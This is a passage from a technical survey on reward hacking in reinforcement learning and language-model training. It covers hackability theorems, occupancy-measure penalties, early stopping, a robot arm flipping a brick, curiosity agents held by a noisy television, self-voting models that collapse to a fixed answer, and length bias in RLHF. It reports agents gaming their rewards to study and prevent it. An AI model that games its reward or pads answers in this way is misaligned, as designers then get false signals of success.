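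Applied to shaping, the theorem means that R + λF is unhackable with respect to R only if adding F leaves the ranking of all policies unchanged, as potential-based shaping does, or if the sum gives every policy the same return. Otherwise, the two rewards rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. This result is stronger than the converse that Ng and colleagues proved in that the disagreement occurs in the designer's own environment, but weaker in that the two policies may not matter. On the straight road from the bicycle section, with the harmless progress bonus of 0.01, an agent that shuttles forever earns about 0.50 in bonuses and never arrives. An agent that rides to the goal on 30% of its attempts, and otherwise stands still, earns about 0.30 in all. The shaped reward ranks the first agent higher, so the two rewards are a hackable pair, even though riding straight to the goal is still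 the best policy.

Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition may be too strict. It counts a behaviour with low proxy reward and high true reward as evidence against the proxy, even if no agent would come across it. Their example is an agent that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. Hackability also doesn't guarantee hacking. They conclude that designers can't make the rewards themselves safe in this sense, so they have to restrict either the policies an agent can reach or how much it optimises.

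### Correlation under a reference policy

Laidlaw and colleagues replaced this standard with one that real proxies can meet. In their definition, a proxy must have a positive correlation r with the true reward over the states and actions that a reference policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy.

The first condition rules out targets that were never plausible. Training on the true reward with its sign reversed also makes things worse, but nobody would call that hacking a proxy. The second condition sets a threshold so that a mediocre result doesn't count as hacking, but it makes the verdict depend on the choice of reference policy. In the pandemic task, the reference policy scores −12.26 and an agent trained on the true reward scores −2.65. A policy that scored −12 would not count as hacking, though it would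 have missed nearly all the available improvement.

A reward that correlates highly with the true objective under the reference policy can still make behaviour worse when it is optimised. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) treats a learned reward as a weighted mix of real acceptability and a spurious feature, and gives an example in which training on a reward that looked predictive lowers the acceptance rate. To reproduce the effect, suppose that half of a language model's replies are acceptable and score 0.5, 49% are unacceptable and score 0, and 1% are unacceptable but have a feature that raises their score to 2.5. The correlation between score and acceptability is 0.67. The policy that maximises the score minus a KL penalty gives acceptable replies 57% of the time when the penalty weight is 1, 41% when it is 0.5, and about 0.2% when it is 0.2.

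### A penalty on unfamiliar states

Laidlaw and colleagues penalise departures from the reference policy's occupancy measure, the share of discounted time that a policy spends in each state taking each action, to keep the policy where the correlation holds. They measure the departure with the χ² divergence, which is the sum over all state-action pairs of the squared difference between the two policies' shares, divided by the reference policy's share. A policy therefore incurs a very large penalty for spending time in a state that the reference policy almost never visits.

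If the new policy stays within the states and actions that the reference policy visits at least occasionally, they prove that

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)) / r,

where each gain is the improvement over the reference policy, in standard deviations of that reward under the reference policy. Suppose r = 0.6 and χ² = 0.25. The subtracted term is then 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. A proxy gain of 0.45 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.08, whereas a proxy gain of 0.3 guarantees nothing. A designer who trains on the proxy minus √χ², with a weight of √(1 − r²) standard deviations of the proxy, is maximising this lower bound. The reference policy itself scores zero on the bound, so a policy that maximises it can't be worse than the reference policy. It may not be any better, and Laidlaw and colleagues also show that improvement is hard to guarantee in general.

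The usual KL penalty instead compares the actions that two policies take in the same state, but small changes in action can lead to very different states. In the insulin task, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each decision took actions close to the reference policy's, but moved the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. For a language model that writes a single reply, comparing actions is equivalent to comparing states.

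The χ² penalty also grows more steeply than the KL penalty. In the heavy-tailed example of the previous section, the two policies that made extreme scores more common had KL divergences of only 0.082 and 0.0017. Their χ² divergences are about 100 and 10,000, so a χ² penalty would strongly discourage both.

χ² is hard to calculate directly in a large environment, so Laidlaw and colleagues trained a second network to distinguish the two policies' states and actions, and estimated the divergence from its output. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs. Traffic and insulin are in thousands.

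| Task | Reference policy | Proxy alone | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomato-watering grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not run |

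All five proxies correlated with the true reward under the reference policy, and all five led to hacking without a penalty. With the occupancy penalty, the traffic and insulin controllers closed about 85% of the gap between the reference policy and a policy trained on the true reward. In the pandemic task the figure was 11%, presumably because good pandemic policies are very different from the reference policy. The penalised tomato-watering robot beat the one trained on the true reward, which suggests that training on the true reward did not fully succeed in that task.

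These results are for the best penalty weight in each case, and finding that weight requires measuring the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues report that the occupancy penalty also works over a wider range of weights than the alternatives, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The penalty's success is weak evidence about the type of failure, because it also prevented metric manipulation, a causal failure, in the tomato task. In that task the robot can earn proxy reward by standing in a sprinkler, from where all the plants appear watered.

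### The angle between two rewards

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains geometrically why the true reward often rises before it falls. Each policy's occupancy measure is a point in a space with one coordinate for each pair of state and action. A policy's return is the sum of each coordinate times the reward for that pair, so a reward function is a direction in this space, and policies further along that direction have higher return. The achievable points form a solid with flat faces, whose corners are deterministic policies. The disagreement between two rewards can be measured as the angle between their directions, after discarding any part of a reward that doesn't affect the ranking of policies. Potential-based shaping changes only that discarded part, so it leaves the angle unchanged.

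A two-dimensional example is enough to show the mechanism. Suppose a traffic controller affects only the average speed x and the flow of cars from the ramp y, both measured in suitable units relative to their values at the start of training. The proxy reward is x and the true reward is 0.6x + 0.8y, so the angle between them is 53 degrees.

At first the controller can raise speed freely, perhaps by smoothing the merge, and it moves straight along x. After one unit it reaches the boundary of what the road allows. The proxy has risen to 1 and the true reward to 0.6. The controller can now gain speed only by admitting fewer cars, so it moves along the boundary, gaining 0.6 of speed and losing 0.8 of flow for each unit it travels. One unit later it reaches a corner, where it can't gain any more speed. The proxy is now 1.6, but the true reward has fallen to 0.32.

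The turning point is where the path meets the boundary. Before it, the true reward must rise as long as the angle between the two rewards is less than 90 degrees. After it, whether the true reward keeps rising depends on that angle and the boundary's slope. If the true reward were 0.87x + 0.5y, which is at 30 degrees to the proxy, it would still rise along the same stretch of boundary, by 0.12 per unit. In more dimensions, the path meets one face after another, and each change of direction can start a decline.

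The same picture explains the theorem about unhackable rewards. If two rewards point in even slightly different directions, some step raises one and lowers the other. An agent that can move in every direction can take that step, but an agent limited to a finite list of policies may have no policy on the list that matches it.

It also suggests why a drop can be abrupt. The highest point in a given direction is always at a corner, and a small change in the reward can make a different corner the highest. Karwowski and colleagues show this in a world with two states and two actions, where the best policy switches corners once the angle between the rewards passes a critical value. The capability thresholds of Pan and colleagues differ because the reward stayed fixed and the agent changed. Still, a stronger agent gets further along the path, and one with finer control over its actions can reach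 more points.

To see how common a decline is, Karwowski and colleagues generated small environments of several kinds, including grids, trees and random transition tables. They drew pairs of random rewards and blended each pair in different proportions to make proxies. In 19.3% of 30,400 cases, the true reward rose and then fell as optimisation increased. The fall tended to be larger and start earlier when the angle was wider. The number of states made no significant difference. The rate isn't comparable with the five out of nine that Pan and colleagues found, because Pan and colleagues wrote their faulty rewards to resemble plausible mistakes, while Karwowski and colleagues generated theirs at random.

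### Stopping at the turning point

A designer who knows that the angle is at most θ can measure how much proxy reward each unit of movement adds, as a fraction of the most that any unit could add, and stop training when that fraction falls below sin θ. In the traffic picture, the fraction is 1 before the boundary and 0.6 after it. The threshold is sin 53°, or 0.8, so training stops at the boundary with a true reward of 0.6. With an angle of 30°, the threshold would be 0.5 and training would continue past the boundary.

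The rule works because the proxy's rate of gain shows how far the path has turned away from the proxy's direction. If that turn and θ together exceed 90 degrees, some reward within θ of the proxy is falling. Laidlaw and colleagues' bound becomes zero at the same kind of point. Their correlation r corresponds to cos θ, so √(1 − r²) is sin θ, and √χ² corresponds to distance travelled. The two methods measure distance differently, since χ² gives more weight to movement into states that the reference policy rarely visits.

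The rule has to stop training before any reward within the angle can fall, even though most of them may still be rising. If the true reward had been 0.6x − 0.8y, also at 53 degrees to the proxy, sliding along the boundary would have raised it from 0.6 to 1.6. The rule would have stopped training at the same place and missed the whole gain.

In the experiments of Karwowski and colleagues, early stopping prevented a decline in every case, but it also lost true reward. The average loss ranged from about 10% in the random environments to 44% in a grid with a cliff along one edge. In the random environments, half of the runs lost about 0.1% or less, while a few lost nearly everything. Only a fifth of all runs would have declined without early stopping, so much of the loss came from stopping runs that would not have declined. Early stopping can also fail to prevent a decline if the designer underestimates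 θ, and the result can then be as bad as with no stopping rule.

### Later tests, and checks before training

The two remedies need r or θ, and a designer seldom knows either exactly. This may not matter much for the occupancy penalty. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) compares the penalty with a method that trains against the worst true reward consistent with a given correlation, using the traffic, tomato, pandemic and insulin tasks. As the assumed correlation went from 0.1 to 0.9, the corresponding penalty weight varied only between about 0.021 and 0.05 in the tomato task, and between 0.035 and 0.08 in the pandemic task, because √(1 − r²) falls only from 0.99 to 0.44 over that range. A designer with a poor estimate of r will therefore set a similar weight to one with a good estimate. However, a designer who knows that the proxy is good can't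 relax the penalty much.

A more serious difficulty is that every weight may fail. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) tests this in small grid worlds with three policies: a safe one, frozen after initial training; one trained on the observed reward, which it hacks; and one trained on the true reward. Each policy's penalised score is J − λD, where J is its observed return, D is its distance from the safe policy, and λ is the weight. In many cases, no λ ranked the policy trained on the true reward above the other two.

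Suppose the safe policy has a return of 1 and the good policy has a return of 2 at a distance of 1. The good policy then beats the safe one only if λ is below 1. If the hacking policy has a return of 5 at a distance of 2, the good policy beats it only if λ is above 3, so no λ makes the good policy win. The penalty works when the hack is much further from familiar behaviour than the improvement is. If the hack's distance were 6, for example, any λ between 0.6 and 1 would work. This doesn't contradict the theorem of Laidlaw and colleagues, which guarantees only that a sufficiently cautious policy will not be worse than the reference policy, but it does mean that their results on traffic and insulin depended partly on the tasks.

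Ideally, a designer would find the fault before training. Checking the correlation under the reference policy is easy if someone can judge a sample of ordinary behaviour, but all five of Laidlaw and colleagues' hackable proxies would have passed this check. The angle is more informative because it also covers behaviour that the reference policy avoids. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating it with an expensive measure of the true reward, such as expert judgement.

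A designer who adds a shaping term already has R and can compare it directly with R + λF, at least in a small environment, though the comparison can't detect an error in R itself. If F is perpendicular to R and of equal length in the geometric picture, a weight λ of 0.1 tilts the sum about 6 degrees away from R, and a weight of 1 tilts it 45 degrees.

Another check follows from the definition of hackability. The designer writes a few simple policies by hand, including some clearly unacceptable ones, and scores them under both the shaped reward and the task reward. Scoring a controller scripted to close the ramp would have exposed the fault in the average-speed reward without any training, but someone would have had to think of closing the ramp.

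When a check finds a fault, changing the reward may have fewer drawbacks than restraining the agent. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) keeps the hand-written proxy and adds a correction learned from preferences. The paper proves that, under its assumptions, the best policy for the repaired reward earns at least as much true reward as the reference policy. Like any F, the correction is a term added to the reward. Unlike potential-based shaping, it has to change which policy is best, as the penalty for covering dirt must in Osei's cleaning world.

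## A block turned upside down and a television: measures the agent can set itself

In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a Lego brick and stack it on another within 7.5 seconds. Agents rewarded only for a finished stack never learned the task, so the researchers added rewards for intermediate steps. In the published version, the arm earns 0.125 for bringing its fingers to the first brick, 0.25 when that brick is at least 3 centimetres above the table, and 1 for a stack. The researchers used height as a proxy for a grasp because they reasoned that the brick could be that high only if the arm was holding it.

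While Popov and colleagues were designing these rewards, one agent turned the red brick over instead of lifting it. They explain that the code calculated the grasping reward from the wrong reference point on the brick. According to Krakovna and colleagues, that point was the brick's underside. The underside normally rests on the table, so the agent could raise it one brick's height by turning the brick over, without gripping anything.

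In a causal diagram, an arrow runs from each cause to its effect. The designers assumed this chain:

grip → height of the brick → height of the underside → reward.

They also assumed an arrow from the grip to the finished stack, since the arm can stack only a brick that it holds. The agent used a chain that they had left out:

push → orientation of the brick → height of the underside → reward.

This second chain has no branch that leads to a stack, so the failure is metric manipulation. It is not adversarial, because the agent didn't have to tamper with any software or know that the height was a score.

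Potential-based shaping would have made stacking the best policy again, but a flip would still have raised the potential and earned an immediate reward. An agent that had never completed a stack might have kept flipping the brick for a long time. A better measure would fix the problem more directly. Krakovna and colleagues suggest also requiring that the top face of the red brick be above its bottom face, and that the bottom face line up with the top of the blue brick. Each condition blocks a way to earn the reward without stacking, but the researchers warn that designers can easily miss a necessary condition.

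Another agent held on to the brick instead of stacking it, because it would have lost the grasping reward before the stacking reward began. Successful policies had returns above 100 in episodes of 150 steps, so the rewards must have come at every step. With the published values, a stack with 100 steps left is worth nearly 100, while holding the brick is worth 25, or at most 50 with an extra reward for moving it towards the second brick. The best policy was therefore to stack, and the agent's failure to find it is a different kind of fault, which belongs to ε in the loss bound.

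Popov and colleagues also trained the agent without shaping terms. They started episodes at random points along the path of a controller that could already do the task, so the agent sometimes began close to a finished stack. The reward for stacking was then enough by itself, and every run learned the task within a million steps. This method removes the proxy but needs a demonstrator.

### A television in the maze

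A designer who cannot list the steps towards a goal may reward novelty instead, hoping that an agent that keeps finding unfamiliar states will eventually reach the task reward. With few states, the bonus can be 1/n on the nth visit to a state. In a video game, nearly every image differs in some detail from every earlier one, so designers often use prediction error instead of counting visits. A separate network predicts what the agent will observe after its next action, and the bonus is the size of the error. The error tends to be large where the network has had little training data, so it serves as a proxy for novelty.

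Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents on this bonus alone in 54 environments, 48 of them Atari games, and used the game scores only for evaluation. The better of their two main versions outscored a random player in 75% of the Atari games. They suggest this is because people design games so that progress brings new sights. In Breakout, for example, each brick that the ball destroys makes the remaining pattern less familiar, while running out of lives brings back the familiar opening. The correlation between novelty and score therefore depends on the game's design, and in a few games curious agents did worse than random ones.

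Burda and colleagues also built a maze of nine rooms with a reward of 1 in the room farthest from the start. Agents trained on this reward alone never found that room, whereas agents with the curiosity bonus typically learned to reach it every time. They then added a television and an action that switched it to a random channel. This slowed learning drastically, although some agents eventually reached the goal consistently.

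Suppose an agent predicts flips of a fair coin, with heads as 1 and tails as 0, and its bonus is the squared prediction error. The best prediction is 0.5, which is wrong by 0.5 every time, so the bonus stays at 0.25 however often the agent flips the coin. If the agent instead gets a bonus of 1/n for its nth visit to a room, that bonus is below 0.25 from the fifth visit on. The total bonus is about 5.2 for 100 visits to the room and 25 for 100 coin flips.

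The coin does not necessarily change which policy is best. Suppose that λ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Flipping the coin forever is then worth 0.25. An agent that knows a route to the goal shorter than about 138 steps earns more by taking it, but one that has not yet found the goal knows of nothing better than flipping and keeps doing it. This may be why the television delayed learning so much without always preventing it.

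The type of failure depends on whether the agent controls the screen. If the television changes channels by itself, the prediction error mixes novelty with noise, and an agent that seeks high error gets some of each, which is regressional failure. The failure becomes extremal once the network can predict the rest of the maze, because the screen is then the only source of error left and the bonus no longer has anything to do with novelty. If the agent has a remote control, it can produce the error itself. An ordinary explorer encounters high error mostly in new rooms, but an agent that keeps changing the channel gets the same error without going anywhere. By the sampling test, this failure is causal.

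The distinction has practical value because a remedy that works in one case fails in the other, even though walking up to a screen is also an action that raises the error without leading anywhere new. One of the networks that Burda and colleagues used learns to infer the agent's action from the images before and after it. Such a network tends to ignore whatever the agent cannot affect, which should include a screen that changes by itself. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) reports that this method became vulnerable once the agent had a remote control.

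### Random network distillation

In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) changed what the second network predicts. A fixed network with random weights turns the image the agent has just seen into a list of numbers, and the predictor learns to reproduce those numbers. The correct output for a given image never changes, so randomness in what happens next no longer matters. With the coin, the predictor soon learns the numbers for heads and tails, and the bonus fades.

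They tested this on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which rewards can be hundreds of steps apart. The average final score was 8,152 with the new bonus, 2,497 with no bonus and 400 with the older one. The agent with the older bonus ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. The experimenters had set the game to repeat the agent's previous action at random, so no network could predict whether one more step at the doorway would take the agent across. The agent could therefore create unpredictable images at any time by standing in the doorway, even though the game had no television.

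The new bonus fades only if the predictor has learned about similar images. If a screen never showed the same image twice, the bonus could last much longer. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) notes that the rate at which the bonus fades is not well defined, because it depends on how the predictor happens to learn.

Even a better measure of novelty is still only a proxy for usefulness. Once the agent had collected all the rewards it could reliably get, it often jumped back and forth over a moving skull. Burda and colleagues suggest that such dangerous moments stayed novel because they were hard to reach and therefore rare in the agent's experience. The bonus also gave the agent too little reason to plan ahead. To finish the first level, it had to save two of its four keys for the last two doors instead of using them on nearer doors for an immediate reward, which it rarely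 did.

### Agreeing with oneself

A language model has even more direct control over a measure that consists of its own answers. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained a model on mathematics problems without an answer key. The model wrote 32 solutions to each problem, and each solution earned a reward of 1 if it ended in the most common answer and 0 otherwise. The method relies on the most common answer being right more often than a single attempt, as it was in Cheng and colleagues' experiment.

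At first this worked well. The model's best accuracy on new competition problems was roughly double its starting accuracy with all three training sets, and with two of them it matched that of a model trained with the correct answers. On the hardest set, DAPO, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 training steps and then fell sharply. At the same time, the reward and the KL divergence from the original model both jumped. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to every problem.

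This reward can reach its maximum of 1 whether the model improves or collapses. Suppose 55% of a model's attempts are correct, and its most common answer is correct on 70% of problems. If training makes it always give its most common answer, accuracy rises to 70% and the average reward rises to 1. A model that answers "0" to every problem also has an average reward of 1. Shafayat and colleagues expect training to end with the model answering every problem the same way whenever that is easier to learn than the mathematics.

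The example contains two failures. In the first, the model becomes certain of a wrong answer on the other 30 problems. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that training on this reward drives the probability of the model's favourite answer towards 1, whether or not it is correct. This failure comes from an imperfect label and most resembles regressional failure. The second failure, the uniform answer, is causal. The designers assumed that sound reasoning would make the answers agree, but the model made them agree directly. *Co-rewarding* (2025) shows a clear case, in which a model trained this way reasoned correctly through a problem and then gave "0" as its final answer.

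One remedy that Shafayat and colleagues tried also tests the causal explanation. They took the most common answers from the original model and kept them as fixed labels throughout training. The labels came from the same kind of vote, but the model in training could no longer influence them. Training became much more stable, and accuracy was comparable to the best achieved with changing labels. Fixed labels do not address the first failure, because any wrong answers from the original vote remain as labels.

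Their other remedies limit how far training goes or make it easier to earn the reward honestly. Known answers to 1% of the DAPO problems were enough to show when to stop. Training on only the easiest third of the problems also delayed the collapse. The designer can select these without an answer key by choosing the problems on which the original model's answers agree most.

Later results suggest that success depends heavily on the model. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), only a model specialised in mathematics stayed stable under majority voting, and only on mathematics problems. When the reward was the model's own confidence, even that model collapsed after about 200 steps. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) still describes the question of when training without labels works as unsettled.

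### A bonus for variety, but only in correct answers

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning*, rewarded a model for varying its solutions to a problem. The model wrote eight solutions to each problem, and each correct final answer earned a reward of 1. The bonus for variety measured how much a solution's wording differed from the other seven, or what share of its formulas appeared in none of them. They had evidence that variety helps, since a model trained on more varied sets of solutions scored 1.8 points higher on mathematics tests than one trained on less varied sets. But a model can easily produce unusual text without making progress on the problem.

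The bonus could change the best policy, although Hu and colleagues present it as potential-based and therefore unable to do so. Grześ showed that this guarantee requires the potential to be zero where an episode stops. By Hu and colleagues' own derivation, the bonuses over a whole solution add up to the diversity score of the finished text, so the potential at the end is not zero.

As precautions, they also capped the bonus, reduced its weight during training, and gave it only for correct answers. To test the third precaution, they compared four versions of the bonus. When all solutions or only wrong ones could get it, test accuracy fell badly and the solutions became extremely long. A length penalty stopped the growth, but accuracy stayed poor. Giving the bonus only for correct answers avoided both problems. The versions differed only in which solutions could get the bonus and whether there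 was a length penalty, so the comparison gives no evidence about the cap.

A cap on the bonus may not be enough if wrong answers can earn it too. If c is the largest possible bonus after weighting, a model may gain reward overall while losing as much as c in accuracy. With c = 0.1, it may gain by making no attempt to solve a problem that it could solve 5% of the time. If only correct answers earn the bonus, an approach that succeeds with probability p earns at most p(1 + c), so with the same c it must succeed at least 4.5% of the time to beat one that succeeds 5% of the time.

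The training algorithm makes the problem worse. It subtracts the average reward of the eight solutions from each reward and divides the result by their standard deviation. If all eight answers are wrong, their rewards differ only in the bonuses, and the division scales these differences to a standard deviation of one, however small they were, so lowering λ has no effect. Under the rule that only correct answers earn a bonus, all eight solutions get zero and the model learns nothing from their variety.

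Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic-Space Exploration and Exploitation in RLVR for LLM Reasoning*, provide some independent support for this rule. They measured how widely a model's internal states ranged while it wrote a solution, and often found a wider range in wrong solutions than in correct ones. A model could still manipulate the metric somewhat by adding a needless formula to a correct solution to make it look unusual. Hu and colleagues report a modest gain overall, averaging 43.1 on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 41.8 for the best rival exploration method they tested.

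### The dog and the barometer

In all the cases so far, the agent got the reward but the designer did not get what they wanted. *Causal Campbell-Goodhart's law and Reinforcement Learning* (Ashton, 2020) describes an agent that fools itself. A dog must decide whether to wear its coat on a walk. It earns 8 for going without a coat in the sun, 4 for wearing one in the rain, and −8 for either mismatch. It can also wait for a step, which earns −1. High air pressure usually brings sun, and a barometer in the house usually shows the pressure correctly. The barometer has a button that sets the reading to high.

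Ashton trained two standard learning algorithms, A2C and DQN, ten times each on this problem. When they could not observe the pressure itself, A2C always learned to wait for a genuine high reading and earned 4.15 on average. DQN always learned to press the button when the reading was low and then go out without a coat, which earned it 2.05.

The loss follows from Ashton's probabilities. After a genuine high reading, the chance of sun is 82%, and going without a coat earns 5.12 on average. After the dog presses the button, the chance is only 50%, so going without a coat earns 0 on average, and the dog has already lost 1 by pressing it. With a low reading, the dog would have done better to put on its coat and leave at once, which earns 1.84 on average.

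Ashton suspects that DQN fails because it learns from a stored mixture of past steps, in which a high reading looks the same whether the pressure or the button caused it. When the dog could see the pressure, DQN learned to wait in all ten runs. Adding the last action to the agent's observations would probably bring a similar improvement.

Ashton classes the problem as metric manipulation and says that, as far as Ashton knew, AI research had not explicitly identified causal Goodhart effects in its failure cases. Garrabrant wrote in 2017 that he knew of no good AI example. Popov and colleagues had already published the flipped brick that year, but they described it as an error in the reward and did not connect it with Goodhart's law. Whether the brick counts as an example also depends on whose mistake is meant. Ashton was looking for an agent that is wrong about how to get its own reward, but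 in the brick case it was the designers who were wrong, about what the reward measured, while the robot arm was right about how to get it.

Garrabrant was partly right that causal errors are easy to avoid, at least for mistakes like the dog's. Pressing the button leads to disappointing walks, and an algorithm that links these walks to the button can correct itself, as A2C did with its default settings. The robot arm gets no such correction, because every flip of the brick earns the reward. Further training reinforces the flipping until a designer notices that the bricks aren't stacked.

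## Rewards for longer, shorter or quicker work

A language model can directly change the length of its answers, just as the robot arm could directly raise the underside of the brick. But a long answer is harder to recognise as a trick, because good answers often need to be long.

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured how much of the apparent benefit of RLHF comes from length. The researchers trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models against learned reward models. The average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens on general questions (the WebGPT dataset), from 203 to 257 on technical questions from Stack Exchange, and from 59 to 94 on conversations (RLCD).

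To isolate the effect of length, they sorted the answers into groups 20 tokens wide and compared the rewards before and after training within each group. Rewards rise within the groups if training improves answers of a given length, but not if it only moves answers into longer groups, which already had higher rewards. On WebGPT, the gain within groups was 2% of the total gain, compared with 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. The WebGPT figure is based on few answers, because the lengths before and after training barely overlapped. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer together, the share was 15%.

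The reward models exaggerated a weak link between length and human preference. In the WebGPT data, always preferring the longer of two answers agrees with the human label 55.7% of the time, barely above chance. But among eight answers to the same question, the reward model's score had an average correlation of 0.72 with length. When the model gave a much higher score to the answer that the human label ranked lower, that answer was nearly always the longer one.

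Singhal and colleagues then threw the reward model away and rewarded length alone. An answer earned

1 − |length/L − 1|,

where L was a target of 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. On WebGPT, a 156-token answer earns 1, and answers of 78 or 234 tokens earn 0.5. A simulated panel of 12 annotators, built on OpenAI's models, compared the results with the original model's answers on 500 requests per dataset. The model trained for length won 56% of the comparisons on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD. The models trained on the learned rewards won 58%, 58% and 63%, so by this measure the learned rewards were worth no more than a token counter.

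### Choosing long answers and training for them

Leo Gao and colleagues use answer length as an example of both extremal and causal failure. They expected causal failure, such as padding, to look like regressional failure in their experiment, but Garrabrant's sampling test is supposed to distinguish the two. Either view can be right, depending on how training makes the answers longer.

Suppose a model's answers to a question average 100 tokens, made up of information and padding. The amounts of information and padding vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 20 tokens, and only information makes an answer better. The longest of eight answers is about 40 tokens longer than average. Information and padding vary equally, so each accounts for half of the difference, and choosing the longest answer gains about 20 tokens of information.

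Now train the model until its average answer is 40 tokens longer. It could do this in two ways:

- It could produce its naturally long answers more often, which adds 20 tokens of information and 20 of padding. The best policy under a KL penalty does exactly this, at a divergence of 1 nat.
- It could learn to pad, which adds 40 tokens of padding and no information. The divergence is then 2 nats.

In the first case, training gives the same result as choosing, and length behaves like a noisy measure of information, so Gao and colleagues are right that causal failure looks regressional. They are certainly right about their best-of-n experiments, which only choose among answers and don't change the model. In the second case, quality stays flat while length rises. A graph of quality against length wouldn't identify the cause, because a proxy that was almost pure noise would also give a nearly flat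 line. The designer could identify it by choosing the longest of eight answers, which raises quality by 20 tokens' worth of information, whereas padding by the model doesn't raise it at all.

Gao and colleagues blur this difference when they describe causal failure as a case where selecting on a feature doesn't raise quality. In their example, selecting long answers does raise quality, but making an answer longer doesn't.

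Singhal and colleagues ran both halves of the comparison. The table gives the win rate against the original model, with the average length in tokens in brackets.

| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest of eight answers | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |
| Trained for length, with KL penalty | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| Trained for length, no KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |

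If rewarding length were a simple causal failure, choosing long answers (first row) would help and training for length (second row) would not. On Stack, both helped by about the same amount, as in the first case of the example. On WebGPT and RLCD, training for length helped, but choosing long answers didn't reliably help.

Singhal and colleagues warn that the simulated judges may favour long answers, but that can't explain the reversal, because the chosen answers were longer than the trained ones and still did worse. They suspect that the KL penalty made the difference. Repetitive text is very unlike the original model's answers, so a model that has to write longer answers without straying far from them may find it easier to be more descriptive. The example is consistent with this, since padding alone produces twice the divergence. Without the penalty, most of the benefit disappeared on WebGPT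 and RLCD, although the answers were longer still. On RLCD they averaged 163 tokens against a target of 120, so this model wasn't very good at earning its own reward.

Choosing long answers may have failed because the sampling test assumes that the designer samples from the population in which proxy and goal went together. In RLCD, the preferred and rejected answers came from differently worded prompts, and the preferred answer was longer in 63.1% of pairs. The longest of eight answers from one model to one prompt is a different kind of long answer, perhaps one that rambles. On this evidence, a reward for moderate length under a KL penalty isn't a causal failure. The weak results without the penalty look more like one, but the designer would need a sample in which longer answers are better to be sure.

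### Teaching a reward model to ignore length

A more direct remedy is to break the link between length and reward in the data. Singhal and colleagues removed preference pairs until the longer answer was preferred half the time, whatever the difference in length. On Stack, this lowered the correlation between length and score from 0.55 to −0.09. The model trained on the new scores wrote 148 tokens on average, fewer than it did before RLHF, and beat the normally trained model in 57% of comparisons. On WebGPT, the balanced reward model predicted preferences little better than chance, and on RLCD the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.62.

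Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, change the answers instead of the sample. In their causal diagram, content and length each affect the answer, which then affects the reward. Content and length vary together in ordinary data, so they use a language model to rewrite answers, changing one while keeping the other roughly fixed.

Kim and colleagues test whether a reward model preferred an answer because of its length. Suppose the model prefers a 200-token answer A to a 100-token answer B. They shorten A to about the length of B without changing its meaning. If the reward model now prefers B, length probably decided the original comparison. When more than half of such rewrites reverse the preference, they add the shortened A and B to the training data with B as the winner. They also train the reward model to prefer an answer to a rewrite of the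 same length with worse content. They report less length bias and more concise answers from the language model.

This repair suits a causal failure because it removes the reward for length itself and keeps the reward for whatever tends to make good answers long. Its weakness is that the new label, which ranks B above the shortened A, comes from the reward model being repaired, on the assumption that the model's scores reflect content once the lengths match. If the model also gives higher scores to a confident tone, training on the new labels will preserve that bias.

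### Penalties on reasoning

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer. Every token takes computing time, and much of the working looks unnecessary, so many designers now add a penalty for length.

*Re²* (2026) drew 128 answers to each problem and found that the shorter ones were typically more likely to be correct. A further experiment suggests a reason. When a model had to continue from just the first 20% of an incorrect answer, its chance of success was usually already substantially lower. An early mistake leads to a wrong answer and presumably also makes the answer longer, so it is a common cause of both.

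Suppose half of a model's attempts start well, take 1,000 tokens and succeed 90% of the time. The other half start badly, take 3,000 tokens and succeed 20% of the time. Average accuracy is 55%, while the shortest of eight attempts is right about 90% of the time. A length penalty would raise average accuracy to about 90% if it taught the model to start every attempt well. It could just as easily teach the model to stop every attempt after 500 tokens, which may leave even the good attempts unfinished.

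The simplest penalty subtracts a fixed amount per token whether or not the answer is right. An appendix to *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) tests this on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model with the reward

1 if correct, 0 if not, minus 0.005 × number of tokens.

The table shows results on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The last column applies the formula to the two averages.

| Training steps | Accuracy | Tokens | Average reward |
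|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53.9% | 78.4 | 0.147 |
| 30 | 41.6% | 48.2 | 0.175 |
| 50 | 35.6% | 29.4 | 0.209 |

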